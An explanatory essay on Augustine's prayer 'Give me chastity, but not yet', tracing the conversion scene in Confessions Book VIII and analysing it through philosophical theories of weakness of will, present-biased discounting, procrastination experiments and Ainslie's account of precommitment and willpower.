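# "Give me chastity, but not yet": Augustine's prayer and the postponement of reform

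## What did Augustine pray, and how did he explain his delay?

In Book VIII of the *Confessions*, Augustine of Hippo (354–430), a North African bishop and the most influential Christian philosopher of antiquity, remembers praying as a boy, "Give me chastity and continence, but not yet" (*Da mihi castitatem et continentiam, sed noli modo*). He wrote the *Confessions* between about 397 and 400 as an address to God about how he had lived and how he came to convert. Philosophers, psychologists and economists quote the prayer because the person praying sincerely wants to reform but also asks to put it off. Pang-White (2000) remarks in *The Fall of Humanity* that Augustine has a reputation as the champion of weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement, largely because so many people have read the *Confessions*.

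WIST (2004), a collection of quotations, lists ten English translations of the prayer published between 1838 and 1983. Eight use "not yet", one uses "not now", and one uses "not just yet". Two of the ten use "self-control" instead of "continence". The Latin word translated as "yet" or "now" is *modo*, which can mean "now" or "in a moment". Augustine uses it three more times in Book VIII, the last time to ask for the opposite of delay.

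In the summer of 386 Augustine was 31 and held the public chair of rhetoric in Milan. By his account, a fellow African called Ponticianus, who had a high post at court, visited him and his friend Alypius, noticed a copy of Paul's letters on a gaming table, and started talking about Antony, the Egyptian monk. He then told them about an afternoon in Trier when he and three colleagues went for a walk in the gardens by the city wall while the emperor was at the circus games. Two of the colleagues wandered into a cottage where some hermits lived and found a Life of Antony. One began to read it, grew angry with himself, and asked his friend what all their work at court was for. At most they could hope to become friends of the emperor, after years of danger, whereas he could become a friend of God at once if he wanted to. He said he would begin "from this hour, in this place", and his friend joined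 him. Both had fiancées, who dedicated their virginity to God when they heard. Ponticianus and the other colleague wept, congratulated the pair, and went back to the palace.

Augustine was horrified at himself as he listened to this. About twelve years earlier, he had read Cicero's *Hortensius*, a now-lost dialogue in praise of philosophy, and resolved to give up worldly happiness for the search for wisdom. He was still putting it off. Here he recalls the prayer as an earlier example of the same delay.

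Augustine prayed "not yet" in his youth, not on the eve of his conversion, as is commonly supposed. He says that he "had entreated" chastity of God "in the very outset of my youth", *in exordio ipsius adulescentiae*. Scholars disagree about how early that was. O'Donnell (1992), in the commentary *Book Eight*, notes that the *Confessions* elsewhere marks the beginning of *adulescentia* at Augustine's sixteenth year, when sexual desire first took hold of him, and a reader of the earlier books would naturally think of that age. Pierre Courcelle put the prayer several years later, when Augustine belonged to the Manichees, a sect whose inner circle practised celibacy. Maurice Testard followed Courcelle with qualifications, stressing that the *Hortensius* itself had invited its readers to continence. Some evidence supports a later date, since in another work Augustine seems to place his excitement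 over the *Hortensius*, which he read at eighteen, at the start of his youth too. But even then, O'Donnell argues, his zeal for continence came to some extent before his Manicheism, and may have been what made the sect attractive. The earlier date fits the wording of the *Confessions* better, and it would mean that Augustine had been waiting for about sixteen years when Ponticianus visited.

In the sentence after the prayer, Augustine explains why he added "not yet". He was afraid that God would hear him soon, and soon cure him of the "disease of concupiscence" (disordered desire, here sexual), which he wanted "satisfied rather than extinguished". This makes it hard to read the prayer as a joke or a pose, since someone who expected no answer would have no need to ask for a delay. The boy feared the cure because he believed it was available and would work.

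### Why marriage would not do

Nobody was demanding that Augustine be celibate. He says that Paul recommended something better than marriage but did not forbid him to marry, and that the church he saw was full of people living in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Augustine of Hippo*, he had lived for about fourteen years with a woman who bore him a son, and had sent her away in Milan so that he could make an advantageous marriage. He could have been baptised and lived as a faithful husband.

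By 386 honours and money no longer attracted Augustine, but the love of women still did, and he described marriage as the softer place that a weak man chooses. O'Donnell thinks that continence and baptism had become a single crisis for him, with continence as the test of whether he was worthy of baptism. Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, encouraged this by speaking early and often in favour of continence. So did the Platonist philosophy Augustine had been reading, which required moral reform before the mind could ascend to God. There is also a hint in the text that only desire drew him towards marriage and that the rest of married life did not appeal to him. If so, fidelity to a wife would have given the desire a lawful outlet without freeing him from it.

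Augustine sometimes used the word "continence" more broadly. Schlabach, in *The grammar of continence in Augustine's doctrine of Christian love*, points to a passage in Book X where it covers curiosity and worldly ambition as well as the flesh, so it comes to mean keeping one's love undivided. In the prayer and in the crisis of Book VIII, though, the continence he is putting off is specifically giving up sex for good.

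For years, Augustine writes, he had told himself that he was delaying because it would be foolish to give up the world for a truth he was not certain of. Now he was certain, and he still delayed. He could not be waiting to find out more, which would be the most innocent explanation of delay. Courcelle tried to treat the crisis at this stage as intellectual, but O'Donnell replies that Book VIII contains not the slightest suggestion that Augustine still had intellectual doubts about Christianity.

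### The chain and the sleeper

Augustine first tries to explain his delay shortly before the visit from Ponticianus. Simplicianus, an old priest who had been Ambrose's teacher, had told him about Marius Victorinus, a celebrated professor of rhetoric in Rome. Victorinus became a Christian late in life and gave up his school when the emperor Julian barred Christians from teaching. Augustine burned to imitate him, but also envied him. He thought Victorinus was as lucky as he was brave, since the law had given him an occasion to do what Augustine could only long to do. Augustine had no such occasion, and his own will bound him like a chain.

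Augustine describes a chain in which a perverse will gives rise to lust, lust becomes habit (*consuetudo*) when a person serves it, and habit becomes necessity when he does not resist it. By 386 Augustine had a new will to worship God freely, but years of practice had made the old one stronger. He writes that the two wills, "one old and the other new", fought each other and pulled his soul apart.

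The first link in the chain is Augustine's own will, and at each later link there was something he did or failed to do. So he holds himself responsible even though the chain ends in something close to compulsion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an "addictive necessity". He had come willingly, he says, to a place where he did not want to be. But he thought the blame was more complicated than this suggests. In a work from about the same time, which O'Donnell quotes, he distinguishes the weakness that people are born with, as a penalty for the first sin, from the weakness that they add by repeated sins of their own, and says that the two together make desire all but invincible. He still thought some habits could be cured. As a preacher he attacked his congregation's habit of swearing, and told them that he had struggled with it himself and won.

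If the chain is a fair description, the boy who prayed "not yet" was wrong to assume that chastity would be about as easy to take up after some years of pleasure. On Augustine's account, those years forged the chain. Someone who postpones a reform is worse placed to carry it out later, largely because of the delay.

Augustine then describes how the delay felt by comparing himself to a man who has to get up. Nobody wants to sleep for ever, and everyone of sound judgement agrees that being awake is better. Yet a man with heavy limbs often puts off shaking himself awake. He is already displeased with his sleep but still enjoys it, though the time to rise has come. In the same way, Augustine writes, he was sure that it was better to give himself up to God's love than to yield to his own desire, but he could answer God's call only with the drowsy words *modo, ecce modo, sine paululum* ("in a moment,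 just a moment, leave me a little while"). He adds, with a pun that English cannot quite keep, that *modo et modo non habebat modum* (his "in a moment" had no measure), and that the "little while" went on for a long while.

The sleeper accepts that he ought to get up and asks only for another moment. The request is reasonable and would do almost no harm, but then he asks again. No single request amounts to a decision to go on sleeping. The boy who prays "not yet" likewise sets no date for the delay to end.

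### Willing in part

When Ponticianus had gone, Augustine went out in turmoil into the small garden of the house, and Alypius followed. He tore his hair, beat his forehead and locked his fingers round his knee. Looking back, he found it odd that he could move his hands at the slightest wish but could not make up his mind. Bodily action, he reasoned, takes ability as well as will, since a man may want to clasp his knee and fail because his arms are tied. Making up his mind took only will, because to will it wholeheartedly would already have been to do it.

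He calls this a *monstrum*, something contrary to nature, but then argues that it is not one.

1. The mind commands the body and the body obeys at once, so promptly that one can hardly tell the order from its execution.
2. The mind commands itself to will something, and meets resistance, although here the one commanding and the one commanded are the same.
3. It would not give the order unless it willed the thing.
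4. But the thing ordered is itself an act of will, and that act does not take place. So the mind must also, to some extent, not will it.
5. Therefore it wills only in part, and commands only in part. If the will were whole it would not be ordering itself to exist, because it would exist already.

Augustine therefore concludes that the apparent monstrosity is a sickness of the mind. Truth lifts the mind but habit weighs it down, so it does not rise as a whole. *Augustine on the "Divided Will"*, a modern English version of these chapters, describes two wills, neither of which is the whole, and "what one has the other lacks."

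The clever fifth step implies that anyone who has to order himself to want something shows by giving the order that he does not yet fully want it, so commanding harder is no remedy. One can fairly object that the argument describes the trouble better than it explains it, since we infer that Augustine's will was partial from the command's failure, then explain the failure by his partial will. His remark about habit, which comes from his earlier account of the chain, breaks this circle, and without it "in part" would be little more than a name for the failure.

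Augustine had once believed a rival explanation, that of the Manichees. They followed a dualistic religion of Persian origin, which in North Africa had become a variety of Christianity and which the state persecuted as a heresy. Their elect lived ascetically and abstained from sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Augustine never joined the elect but was for nine years a "hearer", one of the ordinary adherents. The Manichees taught that good and evil are two opposed substances, both present in a human being. When they saw somebody torn between two wills, they took it as proof that two minds were at war in him, one good and one evil. The doctrine "gave a name to that Other in himself", as O'Donnell puts it, which was part of its attraction for a young man who could not manage chastity.

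Augustine argues against the Manichees that if every conflicting will needs its own nature, a person must have more than the two they allow, one good and one evil. A man may be deciding whether to kill someone with poison or with a dagger, and both wills are evil. He may want at the same time to go to the circus, go to the theatre, rob a house and commit adultery, yet the Manichees do not say that he has four natures. Good wills can also conflict, as when someone must choose between reading Paul, singing a psalm and discussing the gospel. Augustine then supposes that a Catholic is hesitating between the theatre and his own church. The Manichees can grant that the will to go to a Catholic church is good, which they refuse to do, or say that two evil natures are fighting in him, which contradicts their doctrine. Otherwise they must admit that a single soul is wavering. Augustine says of his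 own hesitation, "I it was who willed, I who was unwilling."

This refutation seems to succeed, since conflict alone does not show that there are two natures. It is less clear that the examples resemble his own predicament. The man choosing between circus and theatre is undecided, and his conflict ends once he picks one. Augustine had decided long ago which life was better, but his conflict continued. He seems to see this, because he ends the passage by returning to his own kind of conflict, in which truth makes a person prefer one thing and habit keeps him from putting down the other. He also keeps some of the old language. A few lines after insisting that both wills were his, he borrows Paul's words and says that it was no longer he who did it but the sin that dwelt in him, as a punishment inherited from Adam. He wants the conflict to be entirely his own and also, in some measure, something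 he is suffering, and the garden scene leaves open whether it can be both.

### The garden

Augustine now urged himself on with *modo* ("now"), the same word he had used in his prayer to ask for delay. He kept saying to himself, "Let it be done now, let it be done now" (*ecce modo fiat, modo fiat*), and as he said it he almost acted. He tried again and came closer, but still did not succeed. Although little still held him back, he reports that the nearer the moment came when he would become a different man, the more it horrified him. The horror did not make him turn back, but it left him unable to go forward.

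Augustine feared giving up his pleasures permanently. He imagines his old vanities plucking at his clothes from behind and asking whether he really means to send them away, and whether from that moment this and that will be forbidden to him "for ever". (O'Donnell warns against taking these "old mistresses" for actual women.) Habit asks whether he thinks he can live without them. He also sees Continence as a calm and cheerful woman, surrounded by people of every age who have managed what he cannot, and she tells him that none of them did it by their own strength. This answers the argument about commands. If the will that gives the orders is the same divided will that fails to carry them out, more orders cannot mend it, and help has to come from somewhere else.

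Augustine went off to weep alone under a fig tree and cried out, "How long, how long? Tomorrow, and tomorrow? Why not now?" The last question, *quare non modo?* in Latin, repeats a word from his boyhood prayer, in which he had asked God for *noli modo* ("not yet"). The Latin for "tomorrow", *cras*, sounds rather like a crow's call, and Augustine used the resemblance in later sermons, which O'Donnell cites. He told his congregation that people who keep putting off their conversion have the voice of the raven that Noah sent out from the ark and that never came back.

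Then he heard a child's voice from a nearby house, repeatedly chanting *tolle lege*, "take up and read". He could not think of any children's game with those words, took them as a command from God, and went back to where he had left the volume of Paul. He opened it at a verse in Romans where Paul urges his readers to give up drunkenness and lust, put on Christ, and make no provision for the flesh. He read no further. Augustine says that all his doubt vanished as the sentence ended. Alypius read the next verse, applied it to himself and joined him, and they went indoors to tell Augustine's mother. Augustine no longer wanted a wife or any worldly career.

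It is uncertain how much of this happened as Augustine describes it. Courcelle held that the fig tree was only a symbol and that the voice was not a real child's. Augustine's writings from the following months barely echo the scene. In one, he says he left his profession because of a pain in his chest; in another, he asks who has ever had such a flash of insight that a lust still raging the day before died completely in a single day. O'Donnell finds no convincing reason to doubt the facts, but thinks Augustine selected and arranged them with great art. He adds that when Augustine asked that question, he could not yet know whether his resolution would hold. This caution seems right, since Augustine wrote his account of the divided will as a bishop in his forties, interpreting what he had gone through at 31 through a reading of Paul that he had reached only in the years between.

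The resolution held. He gave up his chair, and Ambrose baptised him at Easter 387. But he still believed he needed to ask God for continence. In Book X, where he examines himself as he is at the time of writing, he repeatedly prays, "Give what you command, and command what you will". O'Donnell cites the scholar Georg Knauer's observation that each time the words imply *da mihi continentiam*, "give me continence".

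## Does "not yet" show weakness of will, or preferences that reverse?

Augustine asked for the delay as a boy and wept over it at 31. People who quote the prayer usually treat the boy and the man as one person, who knows he should reform now and asks to do it later. That description fits the man, but it is less clear that it fits the boy. He may have thought that chastity would be better for him later than now, and if so, he was asking for exactly what he judged best.

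The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the standard definition of weakness of will, or akrasia, as free and intentional action against one's own judgement of which option is best overall. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped the modern debate, held that an agent acts this way when he does one thing intentionally, believes he could do another instead, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. He must hold that judgement at the time he acts. Someone who thought on Monday that he ought to run on Tuesday, but on Tuesday thinks he ought not to, has only changed his mind.

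In 386 Augustine plainly judged that reform was better, but it is less clear that he could have reformed. He says that habit had become necessity, and if he means this literally, his delay was not free and so was not weakness of will. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought that every apparent case of weakness of will could be explained away in a similar manner. On Hare's view, to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is to accept a command to oneself, and nobody can sincerely accept a command and then not carry it out when the time has come and he is able to. So a person who fails to act either could not act, like Medea overwhelmed by passion, or meant only that other people would say he ought to. Augustine's argument that to will wholeheartedly is already to act comes close to Hare's view, although it concerns the will rather than judgement.

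J. L. Austin answers this way of thinking with the example of a college dinner where ice cream is served in one portion per guest and he takes two. He does not snatch or lose control of himself, and he remarks that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Augustine's weeks before Ponticianus visited seem closer to Austin's dinner than to Medea, because he was already certain and carried on with his ordinary life. The hour in the garden is a better candidate for real inability.

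The young Augustine's fear of a quick cure shows what he wanted, but the *Confessions* does not establish what he judged best. Asking God to wait was itself a weak-willed act if he believed he ought to be chaste at once, but not if he believed that some years of pleasure followed by chastity would make the better life.

### Resolutions, and the lack of them

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had been defining the wrong thing, because ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean a failure to keep a resolution. A resolution, in this sense, is an intention formed to hold out against inclinations that one expects to feel. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, quotes his definition of weakness of will as the "unreasonable revision" of a resolution in response to those inclinations. For example, a runner resolves on Monday to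 run five miles on Tuesday because he expects to feel lazy by then. He is weak-willed if he stays at home on Tuesday because he feels lazy, but not if he stays at home because he has broken his leg.

A person can meet either definition without meeting the other. *What in the world is weakness of will?* describes a smoker who admits that it would be best to stop but has never planned to. She acts against her judgement, so she is akratic, but she has no resolution to break. The runner may talk himself into believing that a rest would do him more good, and then he breaks his resolution without acting against his judgement. Alfred Mele and others have questioned whether Holton was right about how people ordinarily use the phrase "weakness of will", and Stroud and Svirsky (2019), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, report that Holton later became less sure.

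By Holton's definition, the boy did not show weakness of will, whatever he judged, because he had made no resolution. The definition also gives less reason to call the man weak-willed than one might expect. Augustine had never started to carry out the resolution he made on reading the *Hortensius*, but it is hard to find a day on which he revised it.

Sarah Stroud thinks procrastination is generally like this, and so is not weakness of will on either definition. According to Arpaly's review of *The Thief of Time*, a collection of essays on procrastination, Stroud argues that akrasia happens at a moment, whereas procrastination happens over time. Holton's kind of weakness also requires a definite intention, and she says procrastinators typically have none, or only an "anemic" one. Someone who always meant to see a doctor "at some point" has not broken any plan by failing to go today. "Not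 yet" fits this argument, since it sets no deadline for the boy to miss. Arpaly doubts that the argument covers people who make a very specific plan and still put it off. Augustine did this in the garden, where "let it be done now" was a very specific plan. Stroud's argument may well hold for most of the sixteen years, but not for the end of them.

### How a preference reverses

In *Rationalité et sciences sociales*, a summary of his Paris lectures, Elster (2006) drops the requirement that act and judgement clash at the same moment, and tries to explain weakness of will by preference reversal. A person prefers a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one while both are far off, but switches to the smaller one when it comes near, although he has learned nothing new. At every moment he may be doing what he then prefers. If his judgement changes along with his preference, he is not akratic.

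Economists and psychologists describe this with a discount function, which gives the present value of a reward worth V that arrives after a delay D. Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, compares three such functions. The table applies each to a choice between 10 units of satisfaction and 15 units a week later. The exponential row uses δ = 0.6 a week, the hyperbolic row uses k = 1, and the present-biased row uses β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

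| Discounting | Present value | 10 now or 15 next week | 10 in 25 weeks or 15 in 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | V × δ^D | 10 against 9: take the 10 | still 10 to 9: take the 10 |
| Hyperbolic | V/(1 + kD) | 10 against 7.5: take the 10 | 0.38 against 0.56: wait for the 15 |
| Present-biased (β, δ) | V if immediate, otherwise β × V × δ^D | 10 against 7.5: take the 10 | 5 against 7.5: wait for the 15 |

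With exponential discounting, each week of delay removes the same proportion of the remaining value, so the ratio between the values of the two rewards never changes. Such an agent is time-consistent, meaning that the passing of time alone does not change his ranking of plans. He can be very impatient, as he is in the table, but his impatience is the same however far away the rewards are.

A hyperbolic curve is steep close to the reward and flat far away from it. Ainslie compares the effect to walking towards a low building that, once you are close enough, hides a taller one behind it. The (β, δ) model produces much the same result with simpler mathematics. In it, δ represents ordinary, consistent discounting, and β applies a single extra discount to everything that is not happening now. Any β below 1 produces present bias, while a β of 1 leaves the function exponential.

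In the talk *Now or Later?*, the Oxford economist Crawford (2014) uses β = 1/2 and δ = 1 to show how such a person procrastinates. Suppose exercise takes effort valued at 6 on the day and brings a benefit valued at 8 later.

- To exercise today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so he does not do it.
- A plan to exercise tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = +1, so he sincerely favours it.
- When tomorrow comes, the cost is immediate again and the sum is back to −2.

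He can go on like this indefinitely. Every day he sincerely means to start the next day, because starting then looks better to him than never starting.

The example can also include Augustine's chain of habit if the cost of exercising rises by 1 each day. On the first day, exercising tomorrow would cost 7, so the plan is worth ½ × (−7 + 8) = +½ and he still makes the promise. On the second day, exercising tomorrow would cost 8, so the plan is worth 0 and he has no reason to prefer it to never exercising. By the third day the plan is worth −½, so the delay has ended even his wish to reform later. Augustine's wish lasted sixteen years, so either the cost rose more slowly than this or, as seems more likely, his growing certainty about Christianity also raised the benefit.

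O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) gives a similar case with a deadline. Someone has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday. With β = 1/2, a naive person, who expects his later selves to carry out today's plan, waits because losing 3 now seems worse than losing half of 5 next week. He reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and misses the film worth 13. A sophisticated person, who foresees what his later selves will do, writes the report on the second Saturday and misses the film worth 5.

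### Could a consistent person say the prayer?

Crawford lists Augustine's prayer among remarks "you would never hear from a time-consistent planner", along with "Next month, I'll quit smoking" and "After Christmas, I'll start eating better". He reasons that, other things equal, if something is beneficial to do next month, it is at least as beneficial to do now. For example, without present bias, exercising today is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and exercising tomorrow is worth 2 or slightly less.

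The claim depends heavily on "other things equal". Suppose that indulgence is worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to someone in five successive periods, because the appetite wears out, and that continence is worth a steady 5. If he reforms at once, he gets 25. If he never reforms, he gets 30. His best plan is to indulge for three periods and then reform, which gives 10 + 8 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 34. In the second period his best plan is still to reform in the fourth, and in the fourth he does, because continence is then worth 5 and indulgence only 4. His plan never changes, so he could sincerely pray "not yet" and still be time-consistent.

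The numbers are invented, but they are close to what the boy seems to have believed. He wanted his desire "satisfied rather than extinguished", as if indulging it would make it shrink. If the older Augustine was right about habit, the boy was wrong to expect this, but his preferences could still have been consistent.

Crawford also argues that the remarks on his list all err in the same direction. People seldom announce that they plan to smoke more next year, or to exercise less. If everyone who postponed a reform were a consistent planner with unusual circumstances, we would expect to hear of postponed indulgences about as often. This seems to me good evidence that present bias is common. It doesn't show whether a particular speaker has it, and other things are hardly equal for a boy of sixteen thinking about the rest of his life.

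Missing a set date, rather than saying "not yet," is therefore the evidence of reversal. If the man in the example reaches the fourth period, finds everything as he expected, and asks for one more period, his ranking has changed only because time has passed. But missing the date is not conclusive if he has learned something, because a consistent agent would also wait if indulgence turned out to be still worth 8.

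A person's choices can also reveal inconsistency when he has announced no date. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a task that someone must do on one of three days. On the first day it takes no effort and brings a later reward of 1. On the second it takes 5 units of effort and brings a later reward of 8, and on the third it takes 1 unit of effort and brings nothing. A naive person with β = 1/2, who gives later effort and rewards half the weight of immediate ones, skips the first day because the second looks better. When the second day comes, the effort seems too great, so he does the task on the third day for no reward. A time-consistent person, however impatient, would never do this, since he could have had the reward of 1 with no effort on the first day.

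As a boy, Augustine set no date for reform that he could later break. In 386 he kept saying "just a moment" and broke many of these short deadlines, though he was no longer waiting to learn anything. This is much better evidence that his preferences reversed than the prayer is. His horror in the garden also grew as the moment of change came nearer, much as hyperbolic discounting gives an unpleasant event more weight as it approaches.

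But present bias does not easily explain why Augustine feared giving up his pleasures "for ever", since it should have made the distant part of that loss look smaller. By his own account, his judgement against the old life stayed the same while he failed to follow it, which is weakness of will in the standard sense. The discount curves may describe how strongly he was drawn each way, but they leave out this conflict between what he judged best and what he did.

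### What people and rats choose

Experimenters have looked for reversals by offering people the same choice for sooner and later dates. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read and colleagues (1999) studied choices between "vices", which give a small reward now but a large loss later, and "virtues", which do the reverse. In one experiment, as Crawford reports, people chose from 24 films, some lowbrow (*Four Weddings and a Funeral*) and some highbrow (*Schindler's List*). Of those choosing for the same night, 66% picked a lowbrow film. The figure was 37% for the following Tuesday and 29% for the Tuesday after that.

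These people chose real films, so the result is more convincing than answers about imaginary money. But the percentages compare choices for different viewing dates, and don't show whether a person who picks *Schindler's List* for Tuesday would swap it when Tuesday comes. The researchers were also studying people's tendency to vary their picks when choosing several things together, and that tendency could explain some of the highbrow choices.

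Ainslie describes a more direct test from 1980, in which students had to put up with an irritating noise. They preferred a short break immediately to a longer break later. When the experimenters delayed both breaks by just 15 seconds, the students preferred the longer one.

Procrastination is slightly different, since it usually means putting off something unpleasant. Ainslie (2010), in *Procrastination*, knew of only one experiment that had met all the criteria for it. Marvin Deluty and colleagues (1983) gave rats repeated chances to avoid a five-second shock to the feet by accepting a half-second shock a few seconds earlier. The rats rarely accepted the brief shock when it would come immediately, but they accepted it in 50% to 95% of trials when it was 20 to 60 seconds away.

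A rat presumably has no view about how it ought to live, and it makes no promises. If its preferences can still reverse, then reversal does not require acting against one's better judgement, and a reversal in a person's preferences is not enough to show that he is weak-willed.

Economists have since tried to measure β in people. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles and found people present-biased on average, though results varied widely between studies and there was some sign that researchers over-report the bias. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang) corrected for selective reporting and estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857), with a stronger bias for consumption than for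 effort. The prayer is about bodily pleasure, so the lower figure is more relevant, although nobody has measured β for giving up sex permanently.

Both figures imply a milder bias than the 1/2 in Crawford's example, which he chose to keep the arithmetic simple. At 0.75, exercising today is worth −6 + 0.75 × 8 = 0, so the person is indifferent between starting now and never starting. At 0.938 it is worth about 1.5, so he would start today if the only alternative were never. But a naive person expects that he could start tomorrow instead, which at 0.938 looks worth almost 1.9, so he waits, and the next day he faces the same comparison. With a constant cost and δ = 1, any β below 1 keeps him waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that a naive person, however slight his bias, can suffer severe losses by repeatedly putting off something unpleasant, whereas a sophisticated person with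 a slight bias loses little.

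## What can make a promise of later reform hold?

A person whose preferences reverse can sincerely promise to reform later and still break the promise, so it needs more than sincerity to hold. Elster (2000) quotes the prayer in a passage on temptations in *Coda*, the closing chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*. His other examples there include a smoker who wants to quit and a person who thinks he ought to save for his old age, both of whom are prone to procrastinate. One remedy the book explores is precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise an option one expects to be tempted by later.

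In Homer's story, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he wants to hear it. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore any order to release him. When he hears the song, he signals to them to untie him, but they row on.

The young Augustine, like Ulysses, wanted someone else to enforce his reform, and God would presumably be harder to dissuade than a crew. But Ulysses made his arrangements before he heard the Sirens, while Augustine was already tempted when he prayed "not yet". He set no date and did not ask God to ignore any later pleas for more time. His only precaution was against being cured too soon. Ulysses' ropes held him to his plan, but the chain Augustine later described, "the iron of my own will", kept him from carrying out his.

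Only someone who expects his resolve to weaken has a reason to commit himself in advance. In the earlier exercise example, going tomorrow is worth +1 to the person today but −2 tomorrow. A sophisticated person foresees this change, so he would give up as much as 1 today for something that makes him go. A fine of more than 2, charged immediately if he stays at home, would be enough. A naive person would give up nothing to be subject to the fine, because he expects to go anyway.

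A person may try to make himself exercise by paying for a gym. Crawford reports a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier of health-club members who paid about $75 a month and went about four times, or $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 a visit. A naive person joins and then doesn't go, while a sophisticated person who knows that membership won't get him to the gym doesn't join.

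Precommitment can work without any such insight. Ainslie trained pigeons to peck a key whose only effect was to stop a tempting alternative to a larger reward from appearing later. While both rewards were still some way off, the pigeons valued the larger one more, and that was enough to make them peck.

Even so, Crawford finds surprisingly little commitment for its own sake in everyday life. Most commitment comes with something else, such as a mortgage with compulsory monthly payments. One exception he lists is Clocky, an alarm clock that runs away until the sleeper gets up and catches it. People may also look for ways around outside controls. Scott-Kakures (2002), in *Breakdown of Will*, a review of Ainslie's book of that name, imagines a smoker who tells everyone he knows that he is quitting, and then starts taking long drives alone in the country.

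### Today's choice as a test case

Ainslie, a psychiatrist, thinks willpower is usually a better defence against procrastination than any outside control. He explains willpower without assuming a special faculty of will. A person notices that his choice today is evidence of how he will choose in similar situations later. If he gives in now, he has less reason to expect he will hold out next time, so he stands to lose a whole series of later rewards.

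Scott-Kakures illustrates the problem with the novelist John Cheever, who recorded in his journals his disgust at his drinking, "and yet each noon I reach for the whiskey bottle". Suppose a drinker faces this choice at noon on four successive days. A drink is worth 5 to him at once, and abstaining brings him a benefit worth 9 a day later. He discounts by the hyperbolic formula V/(1 + D), where V is the value of the reward when it arrives and D is the delay in days. If he considers only today, he drinks, because 9 tomorrow is worth 4.5 to him now. The table shows how, at the first noon, he values three plans for all four days.

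| Plan | Value of each day's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Give in every day | 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 + 1.25 | 10.42 |
| Hold out every day | 4.5 + 3 + 2.25 + 1.8 | 11.55 |
| Give in today, hold out afterwards | 5 + 3 + 2.25 + 1.8 | 12.05 |

Bundling the choices for three or more days makes him prefer holding out every day to giving in every day, although he discounts exactly as before. With two days, the plans tie at 7.5. Bundling works because one extra day of waiting matters less to him for the later choices. It would not help an exponential discounter who preferred the drink today, because he would prefer it for the whole series too.

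But the best plan is to drink today and abstain afterwards. Ainslie identifies this plan with Augustine's prayer. He writes that willpower fails when a person finds a "credible excuse" that lets him expect to be "chaste and continent, but not yet". The plan is worth 12.05 only if the drinker does abstain afterwards. On the second day, with three choices left, one more exception is worth 10.25 and abstaining is worth 9.75, so he has the same reason to drink again. If he drinks every day, he ends up with the plan worth 10.42, the worst of the three.

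Suppose he will either abstain on all three later days or drink on all three. On the same numbers, abstaining on those days is worth 7.05 to him now and drinking is worth 5.42, a difference of 1.63. Abstaining today is worth 0.5 less to him than drinking, so it is worthwhile only if he believes it raises his chance of abstaining later by at least about 31 percentage points. He won't believe this if he is confident of reforming tomorrow whatever he does today, or if he has lapsed so often that he expects to fail in any case. The boy who prayed "not yet" was confident, since he thought God would cure him whenever he asked.

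Ainslie supports the theory with a thought experiment from his colleague John Monterosso. An angel tells someone who is trying to stop smoking that he will never smoke after today, whatever he does now. Should he have a cigarette? Now suppose the angel says instead that he will always smoke after today, whatever he does. In both cases the usual reason for refusing seems to disappear, because today's cigarette no longer affects whether he smokes later.

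There is some experimental evidence too. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) found that people were more willing to wait for larger rewards when they chose for a whole series at once, and Ainslie and Monterosso found the same in rats. These results support the arithmetic of bundling, but it is harder to show that people bundle their choices merely by treating today's as a precedent. When Kirby and Guastello had students choose once a week, those told at the start that their current choice might predict their later ones chose the larger, later reward more often. Ainslie accepts that this isn't definitive proof.

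### Excuses and bright lines

According to Ainslie, a person can make an exception and still trust himself to keep his resolution only if the excuse is rare. Someone who stops work for his son's piano recital, which he had forgotten was today, can expect to work tomorrow, but not if he also stops for his nieces' recitals, their soccer games and his favourite team's games. If he had to look for an excuse, it is probably a bad one, because he could find another tomorrow.

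A promise is easier to keep when a "bright line" separates the permitted exceptions from all others so clearly that the person cannot argue about where a case falls. Ainslie thinks this is why total abstinence is often easier to keep up than moderation. He cites figures suggesting that most smokers manage to quit and about half of alcoholics do, but that only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight for the long term. Dieters cannot stop eating, so they have to judge every meal. The comparison is only suggestive, since tobacco, drink and food differ in many other ways.

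Giving up sex altogether is about as clear a rule as anyone could set. The young Augustine could claim youth as an exception, and this was a fairly good excuse, since one is young only once. But youth has no obvious last day, so the excuse was as good at 25 as at 16.

### Is it a reason or a prediction?

The philosopher Michael Bratman asks why yesterday's choice should give anyone a reason to act today. Scott-Kakures extends the question to a drinker who says "I abstained yesterday, so I'll abstain today", and who seems to be predicting his behaviour instead of deciding what to do. Ainslie can reply that the drinker's reason is the future sober days he expects to lose if he lapses. But the drinker then has to justify that expectation, and his grounds for it are largely the expectation itself, since one lapse may ruin everything because he believes it will.

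The four-day example has a related difficulty. On the last day nothing further is at stake, so the drinker takes the 5. If he foresees this on the third day, he has no reason to abstain then, because abstaining cannot protect the fourth. The same reasoning applies to the second day, and then to the first. Willpower of Ainslie's kind therefore seems to need a series with no known end, or a person who does not reason so far ahead. Giving up drink or sex for good does provide a series with no known end.

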